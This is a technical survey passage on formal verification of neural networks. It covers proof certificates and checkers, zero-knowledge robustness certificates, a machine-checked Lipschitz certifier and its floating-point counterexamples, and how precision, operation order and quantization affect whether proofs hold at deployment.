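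In practice, these certificates are hard to produce and check. The bound for a case depends on the ranges of all the hidden neurons, so the certificate has to justify those too. A GPU bounds many cases at once, and saving this information for each would take a lot of memory and time. The GPU also rounds, so a bound that narrowly proved the property may fail when a checker recomputes it exactly. A checker that uses exact arithmetic on an ordinary processor could also take far longer than the GPU did.

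Duong and colleagues avoid most of these problems by recording only the splits. They modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to record which ReLUs are active or inactive in each closed case, without any multipliers. Their checker reads the network file, rebuilds the equations for each case, and uses Gurobi to confirm that they have no solution. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for each verifier.

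The approach was tested on 400 true properties of 16 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for finding and checking each proof. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN produced quite different proofs. NeuralSAT's proofs had a median of 36 cases, each with hundreds of ReLUs still undecided, so Gurobi had to repeat much of the search. α,β-CROWN's had a median of 180 cases, which were usually simpler.

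This checker relies on Gurobi, a large program that rounds numbers. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors, but the rounding attack on MIPVerify caused errors in Gurobi and two other solvers. Checking a list of splits therefore protects well against bugs in the verifier's own bounds and case search, but it protects less well against rounding errors than checking multipliers exactly.

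Marabou's certificates cover only networks with piecewise-linear activations, and the checker by Duong and colleagues handles only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. Neither covers the vision transformers and tanh networks on which Marabou's 2023 version gave false proofs.

### What still has to be trusted

A checker with a correctness proof removes the verifier's search from the trusted base. Several other parts remain.

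The theorem about the Imandra checker depends on the correctness of Imandra itself and of the compiler and hardware that run it. Proof assistants have many users and applications, so their bugs are more likely to be found than those in a specialised verifier, but some may remain.

The Imandra theorem starts from a matrix of equations and a list of bounds, which other software must produce from the file that stores the network. If that software misread a layer, as auto_LiRPA did with average pooling, the equations at the root of the certificate would describe a different network. The checker would still accept the certificate if every later step were correct. A checker that reads the network file itself could catch the error, unless it used the same faulty code.

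The list of bounds carries a similar risk because it includes ranges for the hidden neurons, which Marabou calculates before the proof begins. If one of these ranges is too narrow, it may exclude a real counterexample, and the checker would then correctly confirm that the remaining conditions have no solution.

A checker cannot verify that the conditions it receives express what the user meant. Suppose someone swaps the distance limits for φ₃, the property about head-on encounters, so that the distance ρ must be at least 1,800 and at most 1,500. No input meets both conditions, so no counterexample exists, and a valid certificate is easy to produce for any network.

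**Real arithmetic.** Even exact multipliers prove a property only of the real-arithmetic network, not of the deployed one.

Research on conventional software suggests that the parts of a system that a proof relies on but does not cover deserve as much attention as the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the verified protocols.

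Three systems are a small sample, and distributed systems fail differently from neural networks. Still, the proofs seemed to eliminate the errors they covered, and the remaining bugs were in parts the developers had assumed to be correct. In neural network verification, the closest equivalents of those parts are the code that reads the network file, the encoding of the property, and the software that runs the deployed network.

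### Certificates that hide the network

An ordinary checker needs the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a network with those weights has the stated property.

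*FairProof*, by Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, applies this idea to fairness, which here means that characteristics such as race or gender do not affect the network's output. The method lists combinations of active and inactive neurons, so it works only for very small networks of around 100 parameters.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which handles much larger networks by checking CROWN's calculations. The company runs CROWN as usual, commits to all the intermediate results, and proves that each follows from the one before. For smooth activations such as tanh, it must also show that a line stays above the curve over a whole range. It only needs to compare the two at the ends of the range and at the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line, because the gap must be smallest at one of these.

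For a ReLU network with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA took 226 seconds to produce a proof and under 10 seconds to check it. CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds. The PANDA times exclude the steps that hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect those steps to add only a small constant factor.

Rounding is a bigger problem in zero-knowledge proofs than in ordinary verifiers because the proofs work with whole numbers. Software has to convert each weight and bound into an integer, usually with fewer digits than floating-point arithmetic provides. Suppose the true upper limit on an output is 2.504, the property requires at most 2.5, and the system keeps two decimal places. If it rounds down, the limit becomes 2.50 and the system wrongly concludes that the property holds. The cryptographic proof is still valid because it shows only that the company followed the procedure.

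In *Azkaban*, Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) report that earlier protocols overlooked rounding error and could therefore certify false properties. Azkaban represents each value as an interval wide enough to include this error, as outward rounding does in ordinary verifiers. It is also up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system for individual fairness.

PANDA does not have this guarantee. Zhong and colleagues state that it proves the conditions for the rounded network, not for the original floating-point one. They tested PANDA only on properties that CROWN had proved, and it confirmed all of them. The experiment therefore could not show whether PANDA would also accept properties that CROWN rejects, which is where false proofs would appear. They report that PANDA is faster than Azkaban and produces much smaller proofs, and they suggest adapting Azkaban's intervals to make PANDA provably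 sound.

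## A machine-checked robustness certifier and the counterexamples to it

In 2025, three researchers published a robustness certifier with machine-checked code that computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. A year later, one of them published a repair, along with inputs that the original certifies even though the running network changes its answer within the certified distance. The failure came from assuming that the deployed network, which does make rounding errors, behaves like the idealised one, not from the certifier's code or arithmetic.

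### Certifying an answer from its margin

The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. Distance is the overall length of the change, as in ℓ₂ robustness. The certifier doesn't split cases or bound individual neurons.

The output that matters for robustness is the margin m_i(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x), the lead of the chosen class y over another class i. If L_i is a Lipschitz constant for this margin, no input within ε of x can reduce the lead by more than L_i·ε. The network is therefore locally robust at x if

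m_i(x) > L_i·ε for every class i other than y.

A valid L_i is the product of one number per layer. For each layer before the last, that number is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the last layer, it is the length of the difference between the weights for class y and those for class i. Biases and ReLUs don't increase the product, because a bias shifts any two values by the same amount and a ReLU never moves them further apart.

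The two neurons from the earlier worked example, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), can serve as the scores of two classes. Their weight matrix stretches every vector by √2, and the margin h₁ − h₂ has weights (1, −1), which have length √2, so L = √2 · √2 = 2. At x = (0.5, 0.3), the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.6. The input passes for ε = 0.25, because L·ε = 0.5 is less than the margin, and fails for ε = 0.35, because L·ε = 0.7 is greater. The failure is correct because the two classes tie at (0.5, 0), which is 0.3 from x.

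The check can also be too strict. The margin at (0.1, 0.5) is again 0.6, so the certifier again certifies only up to a distance of 0.3, although the nearest tie is 0.42 away. The network is less sensitive around that point because the second neuron is inactive there, but a single constant for the whole input space cannot reflect this.

In return, L has to be computed only once per network, and certifying an answer then takes a few multiplications and comparisons. The constants of ordinary networks are usually too large to certify much, so *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) built a training method around this check. The method adds an extra output that has the highest score whenever the check fails, and training penalises the network each time this happens. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has since scaled Lipschitz certification from small classifiers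 to networks with one to two billion parameters.

### Three faults in the earlier code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to obtain false certificates from the program that Leino and colleagues released.

The first came from the routine that estimates spectral norms. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weights and rescales the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before rescaling, which makes the estimate too low when the weights are small. Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier not trained for robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's function unchanged. At ε = 1.58, the program counted 98.42% of the test images as both correctly classified and robust, but an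 attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Leino and colleagues had reached 63% at that radius with a network trained for robustness.

The second fault was in the margin check, which skipped every class whose score equalled the winner's. If all the scores were tied, no class was left to compare, and the program certified the input for any ε. The third fault was caused by rounding. For extremely small weights, the program computed L as 0 and certified everything.

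Fixing the code would not have been enough, because the norm estimate approaches the true value from below. L may therefore be slightly too small wherever the routine stops, but a proof requires that it never be too small.

### What the machine-checked proof covers

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether code meets its stated conditions. They replaced the norm estimate with Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. The iteration starts from the Frobenius norm of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is never less than the spectral norm. Replacing a matrix M with MᵀM squares its spectral norm, so the square root of the Frobenius norm of MᵀM is also an upper limit on the spectral norm of M, and usually a closer one. For the matrix in the example, the limits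 after zero, one, two and three steps are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, and the true norm is 1.41.

Dafny stores every number as an exact fraction. To stop the fractions from growing too long, the program cuts them off after 16 decimal places at each step and adds an upper limit on the resulting error. It computes square roots with a method that always errs upwards.

According to the theorem, if the program certifies a list of scores v′ at a distance ε, then for every input on which the network produces exactly v′, all inputs within ε of it receive the same class. Dafny checked the code that computes L and the code that compares it with the margins. The proof takes three textbook facts as axioms: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about norms that Gram iteration uses.

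On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the new program certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, 0.02 percentage points less than the unverified program. Attacks showed that the true figure could be at most 1.72 points higher. Computing L took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. Certifying each answer then took about 8 milliseconds.

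The theorem covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it treats their computations as real-number arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues state that the network will actually run in floating-point arithmetic, and they call closing this gap a key task for future research.

### Counterexamples in 32-bit arithmetic

Toby Murray, one of the certifier's three developers, shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the gap matters, even though L usually overstates a network's sensitivity. This slack is not enough to absorb the rounding.

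Murray's search starts from a test image and looks for a nearby point that the network classifies differently. It then narrows down the line between the two until it has a pair, x and x′, that the running network classifies differently even though the certifier approves x for a radius as large as the distance between them. Finally, it moves x outwards to make the radius as large as possible. A separate check in exact arithmetic confirms the distance and the certificate. The search produced 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers in each of three number formats.

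In 32-bit arithmetic, the certified radii of these pairs range from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The standard test radii for the three networks are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, at least 70,000 times as large. Murray also searched at the standard radii, starting from every test image the certifier approves there and considering only images with the usual 256 brightness levels. This search found no counterexamples. It could have missed one, but the repaired certifier later proved most of these images robust in 32-bit arithmetic as well.

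The results change if an adversary chooses the network's weights and biases. Murray added very large biases to the last hidden layer and chose the output layer's biases to cancel them. The modified digit classifier still classifies 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approves 9,549 of the 10,000 at ε = 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found, within the certified distance, an ordinary 256-level image that the running network puts in a different class. With the same change, Murray found 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 370 on CIFAR-10. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true counts may be higher.

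When large values cancel, their rounding errors can remain in the result, as in the attack on MIPVerify. These errors can be large because the gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers grow with the numbers' size. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart. In exact arithmetic, adding 1,000,000 to x and subtracting it again returns x, so the calculation has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.3125 for x = 0.343 and 0.375 for x = 0.344. The input changed by 0.001 and the output by 0.0625, which is 62.5 times as much. L cannot account for these errors because it depends only on the weights, not the biases.

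### Whether the proof failed

None of these counterexamples contradicts the theorem Dafny checked. The theorem applies to inputs for which the real-arithmetic network produces exactly the scores v′, but the certifier received scores from a 32-bit run. The real-arithmetic network would have produced slightly different scores for the same image, so the theorem's condition was not met. The networks with large biases also fall outside the theorem because it assumes networks have no biases, although the argument on paper extends to them easily.

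A user who runs the certifier on a deployed network wants to know whether that network's answer will stay the same if the image changes slightly. The counterexamples show that a certificate doesn't guarantee this.

The failure has little practical importance for the normally trained networks. One brightness step in a single pixel is a change of about 0.004, roughly 2,000 times the largest radius at which Murray found a 32-bit counterexample, so no two different 256-level images are close enough to form such a counterexample.

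The modified networks are harder to dismiss because Tobler and colleagues had warned about an adversary who posts a network online and advertises it as robust. They presented the faults in the earlier program as a danger to anyone who downloads such a network. Their own certifier can also issue false certificates for such a network, though in the known examples it does so far less often, with 24 for digits compared with the earlier program's 8,682. Whether the certifier is good enough therefore depends on whether its user trusts the source of the network.

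### A bound on the rounding error

Small changes can make the outputs of a 32-bit network jump, so L is unreliable for such a network. Murray's repair keeps the L of the real-arithmetic network and adds two error terms. Let x be the image to certify and x′ any other input within ε of x.

1. The computed margin at x exceeds the exact margin at x by at most E₁.
2. The exact margin falls by at most L·ε between x and x′.
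3. The computed margin at x′ is at most E₂ below the exact one.

The running network therefore keeps its answer if, for every other class,

computed margin at x − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

In the two-neuron example, the margin was 0.6 and L was 2. For ε = 0.299, L·ε is 0.598, so the original check passes with 0.002 to spare. If E₁ and E₂ add up to 0.003, the new check fails.

The error terms come from a limit D on the distance between the computed and exact values after each layer. D is 0 at the input and grows according to

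D_new = α·D_old + β,

where α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm and accounts for errors passed on from earlier layers. The term β covers the layer's own rounding. It grows with the number of products in each sum and with the largest values that any input within ε could send to the layer. For a sum of 784 products, one for each pixel of a digit image, the relative error of 32-bit arithmetic is at most about 0.005%. The formula fails if a value exceeds the largest number the format can hold, so the certifier first rules this out for every layer.

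Murray proved these bounds in the Rocq proof assistant. A further theorem covers a version of Gram iteration that uses 64-bit arithmetic and tracks its rounding errors. This version takes 19.5 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 19 hours for the exact version, and the two versions' norms agree to within a few parts in 100 billion on the three image classifiers.

Someone evaluating a network before deployment can reduce the error terms by running it on x in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The difference between the results, plus the tiny worst-case error of the 64-bit run, gives a proven bound on the 32-bit run's error, which replaces the looser estimate behind E₁. A second variant also uses the 64-bit run to narrow the range of values that inputs near x can produce, which reduces E₂.

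### What the repair costs

The repaired certifier rejected every counterexample. It also certified nothing at the standard radii for the networks with large biases, so it withdrew thousands of certificates that no attack had refuted.

The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classifies correctly and that a tool certifies as robust. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits, and the table uses its 62-class and 47-class versions. The last two columns give the results for DeepPoly, as implemented in the verifier ERAN.

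| Network | Lipschitz, real arithmetic | Lipschitz, 32-bit | Lipschitz, 32-bit with measurements | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

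The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the share of images certified as robust, out of all images including wrongly classified ones, fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while L·ε, the margin that the original check required, grows with ε. The input vector's length is about 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε on EMNIST, so the error terms are much larger relative to that margin on CIFAR-10. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.16 percentage points on the same measure.

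Width has a smaller effect. On networks that classify simulated particle collisions, widening each hidden layer from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, and using measurements reduced it to at most 1.4.

The number format matters far more. With 64-bit arithmetic, the repair doesn't reduce the number of test images certified for any of the image classifiers, but with 16-bit arithmetic the error terms become so large that no images are certified. The method therefore offers no useful guarantee for networks that use 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory, which also have the largest rounding errors.

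### The comparison with ERAN

ERAN can also account for rounding in the deployed network, and Murray knew of no other public verifier that does so for networks of this size. With its built-in 32-bit setting, ERAN proved 90.46% of the digit images correct and robust, but at most 0.02% of the images in each of the other four sets. In that setting, ERAN also runs its own analysis in 32-bit arithmetic, so its rounding errors accumulate along with the network's. Murray therefore modified ERAN to analyse the network in 64-bit arithmetic while still allowing for 32-bit rounding in the network's multiplications. This version omits some of the rounding in additions, so the last column of the table favours ERAN.

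Even so, ERAN kept only 1.3% to 70% of its real-arithmetic results on four of the five networks. It adds an allowance for rounding to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound as it works back through the layers, whereas the Lipschitz method adds its allowance once, to the final margin. The Lipschitz method was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU.

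The choice of networks favours the Lipschitz method, because all five were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, but ERAN had the easier task. It limits the change in each pixel instead of the overall distance, and Murray set that limit so that every image ERAN had to cover was also within the Lipschitz method's radius. The comparison is good evidence that accounting for rounding can take little computation on networks trained for this kind of certification, but it doesn't show how the two tools would compare on other networks.

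### What the repaired certificate still relies on

The Rocq proof assumes as an axiom that a spectral norm function exists, instead of constructing one. Nine more axioms state its properties, such as that it never exceeds the Frobenius norm. All are standard results, so the main risk is an error in writing them down. The proof also uses up to six axioms from Rocq's standard library, mostly about classical logic and real numbers.

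A larger gap is that nobody has proved that the Python program issuing the certificates follows the theorems. The 2025 certifier's code was verified, though its theorem was about the real-arithmetic network rather than the 32-bit network that the new theorem covers. In the new program, a programming mistake like the one that skipped tied classes could again produce false certificates. Murray's tests make a gross error unlikely, since the program rejected all the known counterexamples and its norms closely match those of the verified certifier.

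The theorem also assumes standard floating-point rules, which software doesn't always follow. Murray found that TensorFlow, the library used to train the networks, replaces 32-bit results smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ with zero, and ran the experiments on other software for that reason. The bounds have been extended to this behaviour on paper but not yet in Rocq. The error bound for a weighted sum holds for any order of addition, although the Rocq proof covers only one order. Neither the bound nor the proof covers fused operations or specialised hardware that rounds in other ways.

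## Precision, operation order and hardware at deployment

A network's outputs depend not only on its weights and biases but also on how many digits the computer keeps, the order in which it adds numbers, and the software and hardware it uses. A proof that holds for one way of running a network may therefore not hold for another, even if the weights are identical.

### How the same weights give different outputs

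Suppose a neuron has to add 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, in that order. The exact answer is 1. The 32-bit floating-point format stores 24 binary digits, but 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) needs 25, so a 32-bit program rounds it to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0. A 64-bit program gets 1 because its format stores 53 binary digits.

A 32-bit program can also get the exact answer, 1, if it first subtracts 2²⁴ from 2²⁴ to get 0 and then adds 1. The same neuron with the same inputs can therefore return 0 or 1, depending on the order of operations, and later layers compute from whichever value it returns.

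The people who train a network seldom choose the order in which it adds numbers. Software libraries split long sums into parts that a processor can add simultaneously, and the split can change with the processor, the library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the network handles at once. Because parallel calculations may finish in a different order each time, even two runs on the same machine can give different results.

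### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that a verifier's bounds might offer. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds the verifier computes for an output over a region C.

- **Theoretical soundness:** l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in C, where f is the real-arithmetic network. The verifier may itself use floating-point arithmetic, as long as its limits remain valid.
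- **Practical soundness:** l ≤ y ≤ u for every x in C and every output y that the deployed network can produce for x.

Outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, gives theoretical soundness. Szász and colleagues proved that neither it nor the other variants of interval analysis that verifiers use for this purpose give practical soundness.

For example, in the three-number sum, a 32-bit verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 0, then exactly 1, so its interval is [1, 1]. This contains the true answer but not the 0 that a deployed network outputs if it adds the 1 first. A 64-bit verifier also gets [1, 1], whatever order it uses. Only a 32-bit verifier that adds the 1 first gets an interval that includes 0. It rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴ and up to 2²⁴ + 2, which gives [0, 2] after the subtraction.

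Interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier repeats the network's operations in the same order and precision. Rounding to the nearest number gives a result between rounding down and rounding up, so each deployed value stays inside its interval. The verifier therefore has to know the order, or cover every order the deployment might use. The number of ways to add a set of numbers grows from three for three numbers to more than 34 million for ten, and a neuron that takes a digit image as input adds 784 products. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

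### Networks that behave differently after verification

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of their environment, such as the order and precision of floating-point operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. They tested several well-known verification methods on these networks, and all of them could be misled.

This is a serious problem for anyone who gets a network from a supplier they don't trust. The supplier could deliver a network that passes verification and does well in the buyer's tests, then fails when the buyer moves it to another machine or processes images in larger batches. A buyer who tries some labelled images on the final system would quickly notice a large drop in accuracy, but a change that affected only a few inputs would be much harder to find that way.

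The experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary networks lose a proven property at deployment, because its networks were designed to lose one. Other evidence suggests that the risk is small for 32-bit networks with comfortable margins. For example, Murray found no counterexamples among ordinary images at the standard radii for three normally trained classifiers. But borderline cases can occur without an attacker. Kaulen and colleagues reported that some counterexamples in the 2025 competition stopped working on different hardware.

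Researchers have also measured larger differences, but these have more than one cause. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Lucas Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated a training run on different platforms. Repeating the training also changes the weights, so this figure doesn't compare one network on two machines. They also cite a 6% difference for a complete image recognition system, but that figure includes the effects of camera noise and image processing.

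### The implementation gap

Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX, a standard format for exchanging neural networks. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network in this file and the deployed network. Most verification papers assume that a proof about the network in the file also applies to the deployed one.

Part of the gap comes from converting the original network to ONNX, a largely manual step that nobody verifies. The format also has no formal definition of what its operations compute. In September 2024, its documentation described convolution in one sentence with no formula and left other details to software libraries' documentation. A working group has begun developing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

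More of the gap appears when the network runs. An ONNX file doesn't fix the order of additions, and the software that executes it can make several other choices:

- It may compute a convolution with a plain loop, as a matrix multiplication, or with the Winograd or Fourier method. On GPUs, researchers have seen the choice vary between runs.
- It may merge neighbouring layers to save time, which changes where rounding occurs.
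- It may use any of several approximations for functions such as the exponential, because common compilers don't always round these correctly.
- It may rearrange a formula to avoid overflow.

Softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of 100 is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. To avoid this overflow, a library can first subtract the same constant from every score. This leaves the probabilities unchanged in real arithmetic but changes the rounding, and the only way to tell whether a library does it is to read its source code.

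### Quantized networks

Phones and embedded devices often run networks in whole numbers, because integer arithmetic needs less memory, time and energy. Converting a network to whole numbers is called quantization. A format with F fractional bits stores a weight w as the whole number nearest to 2ᶠ · w. With F = 4, for example, a weight of 0.3 becomes 5, which represents 5/16, or 0.3125. To compute a neuron's output, the device multiplies the inputs by the stored weights, adds the products, divides the total by 2ᶠ, drops the remainder, adds the bias and applies the activation function.

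In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) show that a network need not become steadily more robust as the number of bits rises. The value 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. A property that requires this value to be at least 0.3 therefore holds with one bit, fails with two and holds again with three.

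They also built a seven-neuron network whose robustness changes in this way. For the input 1.5, the versions with one and three fractional bits give the same class to every input within distance 1, but the version with two gives a different class at 2.5. A proof for a network at one precision therefore may not hold at a higher or lower precision.

To check quantized networks directly, Giacobbe and colleagues translated every operation into conditions on individual bits and passed them to Boolector, an SMT solver for binary numbers of fixed length. The method is complete and follows the integer calculation exactly. They tested it on a digit classifier with 96 hidden neurons, allowing each pixel to change by one or two brightness levels. For comparison, they checked the original network with Reluplex.

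Every column except the last covers the 244 test images for which every check finished. The last column gives the median over all checks at each precision. The two middle columns show how often the original and quantized networks differed in robustness.

| Total bits | Accuracy | Robust | Only original robust | Only quantized robust | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 min |
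| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

For a quarter of the images, a proof about the original network would not have held for the 6-bit network. The 6-bit network may misclassify many of these images even when they are unchanged, since the original network had an accuracy of 94.7%. At 9 and 10 bits, 0.4% corresponds to a single image. The share of robust images never falls as bits are added, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and had counterexamples at 9 and 10.

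Counterexamples do not always carry over either. In cases where both the original and the 10-bit network had counterexamples, about 20% of those Reluplex found for the original were not counterexamples for the 10-bit network.

Quantization can affect other properties too. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and computed the largest difference in prediction between two students who differ only in gender. The difference was 15 points when the network was quantized to 9 or 10 bits, and 21 points at 6 or 7 bits. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

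The bit-level method soon becomes too slow as the number of bits increases. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, it proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits, but every check at 7 bits or more exceeded the 16-hour limit. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas instead translate the exact integer calculation into a mixed-integer program. On most of their benchmarks, this solved significantly more problems than the bit-level methods and was about ten times as fast on problems that both could solve.

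In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues proved that a form of the verification problem for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly over a very long time. Most computer scientists believe it contains harder problems than NP. Many readers took the result to mean that quantization itself makes verification harder.

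Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, trace the difference to the properties being checked. The 2021 proof used a language that can describe individual bits of the inputs and outputs, whereas the usual properties are linear conditions. They prove that verifying a network already stored in a fixed number format is NP-complete with linear conditions, as it is for real-arithmetic networks, and remains NP-complete with conditions on bits. The PSPACE result applies when conditions on bits are combined with a number format that the user specifies separately from the network. These results don't make quantized networks quick to verify, but they remove one theoretical reason to think they must be harder to verify than ordinary ones.

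### Verifying the code

The most direct way to close the implementation gap is to verify the program that will run. General-purpose software verifiers can analyse C code, including its floating-point operations, and have found bugs in large industrial programs. However, they did poorly on neural networks in tests by Manino and colleagues.

The earlier SoftSign example, x/(|x| + 1), shows that even a one-line function can lose a property when it becomes a program. The exact function always increases, but the 32-bit version falls slightly just above x = 15 because it rounds the denominator. At x = 15.00000286, the exact denominator is 16.00000286, halfway between the two nearest 32-bit numbers, which are about 16.0000019 and 16.0000038. The standard rule for ties selects the larger one here. The denominator has then grown by a bigger proportion than the numerator, so the result is lower than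 at x = 15.

There are other cases like SoftSign. Manino and colleagues wrote 115 properties based on textbook facts about mathematical and activation functions, for example that a function is symmetric around zero or never decreases. They tried every possible 32-bit input and found that 29 of the properties fail.

These properties are part of NeuroCodeBench 2.0, their benchmark of 912 programs. The rest covers complete networks and single layers with 2 to 10 inputs. The correct answers come from exhaustive tests, the way the networks were built, or earlier competition results. When they used competition results, they had to trust the "holds" verdicts of verifiers that reason about real arithmetic.

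| Software verifier | Correct | False "holds" | False "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the wrong answers are false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't make an unsafe network look safe. PeSCo's ten false "holds" verdicts are more dangerous, and all of them concern networks that encode logic formulas.

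The tools solved a much smaller share of the problems as the code grew. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers, less than 10% in each group of complete networks, and none in a group of networks that predict how physical systems evolve. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, solved 16 of 108 problems about one family of networks. Ten of those 16 involved the smallest networks, whose layers are four neurons wide.

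Calls to the C mathematical library also caused problems. The language standard leaves details of functions such as the exponential to each implementation, so a tool may be unable to determine what the function returns. Manino and colleagues added the source code of one open-source library to the 180 affected programs. This removed nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka, with little loss of correct ones. CPAChecker and PeSCo answered more questions than before, but most of their answers were wrong.

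Software verifiers also have bugs. Older versions of ESBMC gave up to 295 wrong answers on the benchmark because of a mistake in a general proof method. ESBMC's developers discovered the mistake only after the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 version made no errors. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but made ten errors. The 2026 version solved only 114 problems, with no errors.

### Comparing the remedies

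A developer who wants a proof to apply to the deployed network can fix the environment, switch to integer arithmetic or verify the code.

The developer can fix the deployment environment by specifying the processor, library version, number format, batch size and algorithm for each layer, and prohibiting changes. PyTorch has settings that make the choice of algorithm repeatable, but the ONNX runtime does not. For a proof to be valid, the verifier must also reproduce the fixed sequence of operations or allow for its rounding errors, because a repeatable network can still give the same wrong answer every time. Any later update to the software or hardware may require a new proof, and the developer gives up some of the speed gained from automatic optimisation.

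A verifier can avoid depending on one exact order of operations by using an error bound that holds for every order, as Murray does with the deviation bound. Such a bound is looser, which can leave true properties unproved, and it still assumes a particular precision and standard rounding. Another option is FMIPVerify, which builds floating-point rounding into a mixed-integer program, but its published tests used images of only 7 by 7 pixels.

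Integer addition gives the same total in any order, provided nothing overflows. In an 8-bit network, the product of two numbers fits in 16 bits, and summing 784 such products requires at most 10 more bits. The 26-bit total fits easily in a 32-bit integer, so splitting the sum differently on another processor cannot change it. This removes the main cause of the disagreements that Szász and colleagues exploit.

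The developer still has to specify how the device rounds after each layer, and check the quantized network instead of relying on a proof about the original. In small formats, using more bits to extend the range leaves fewer for the fraction. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) proposes a training method that keeps a network's internal state within a safe set, away from values that could overflow. This can reduce the risk of overflow, but a separate proof is still needed to show that a particular implementation meets its numerical limits.

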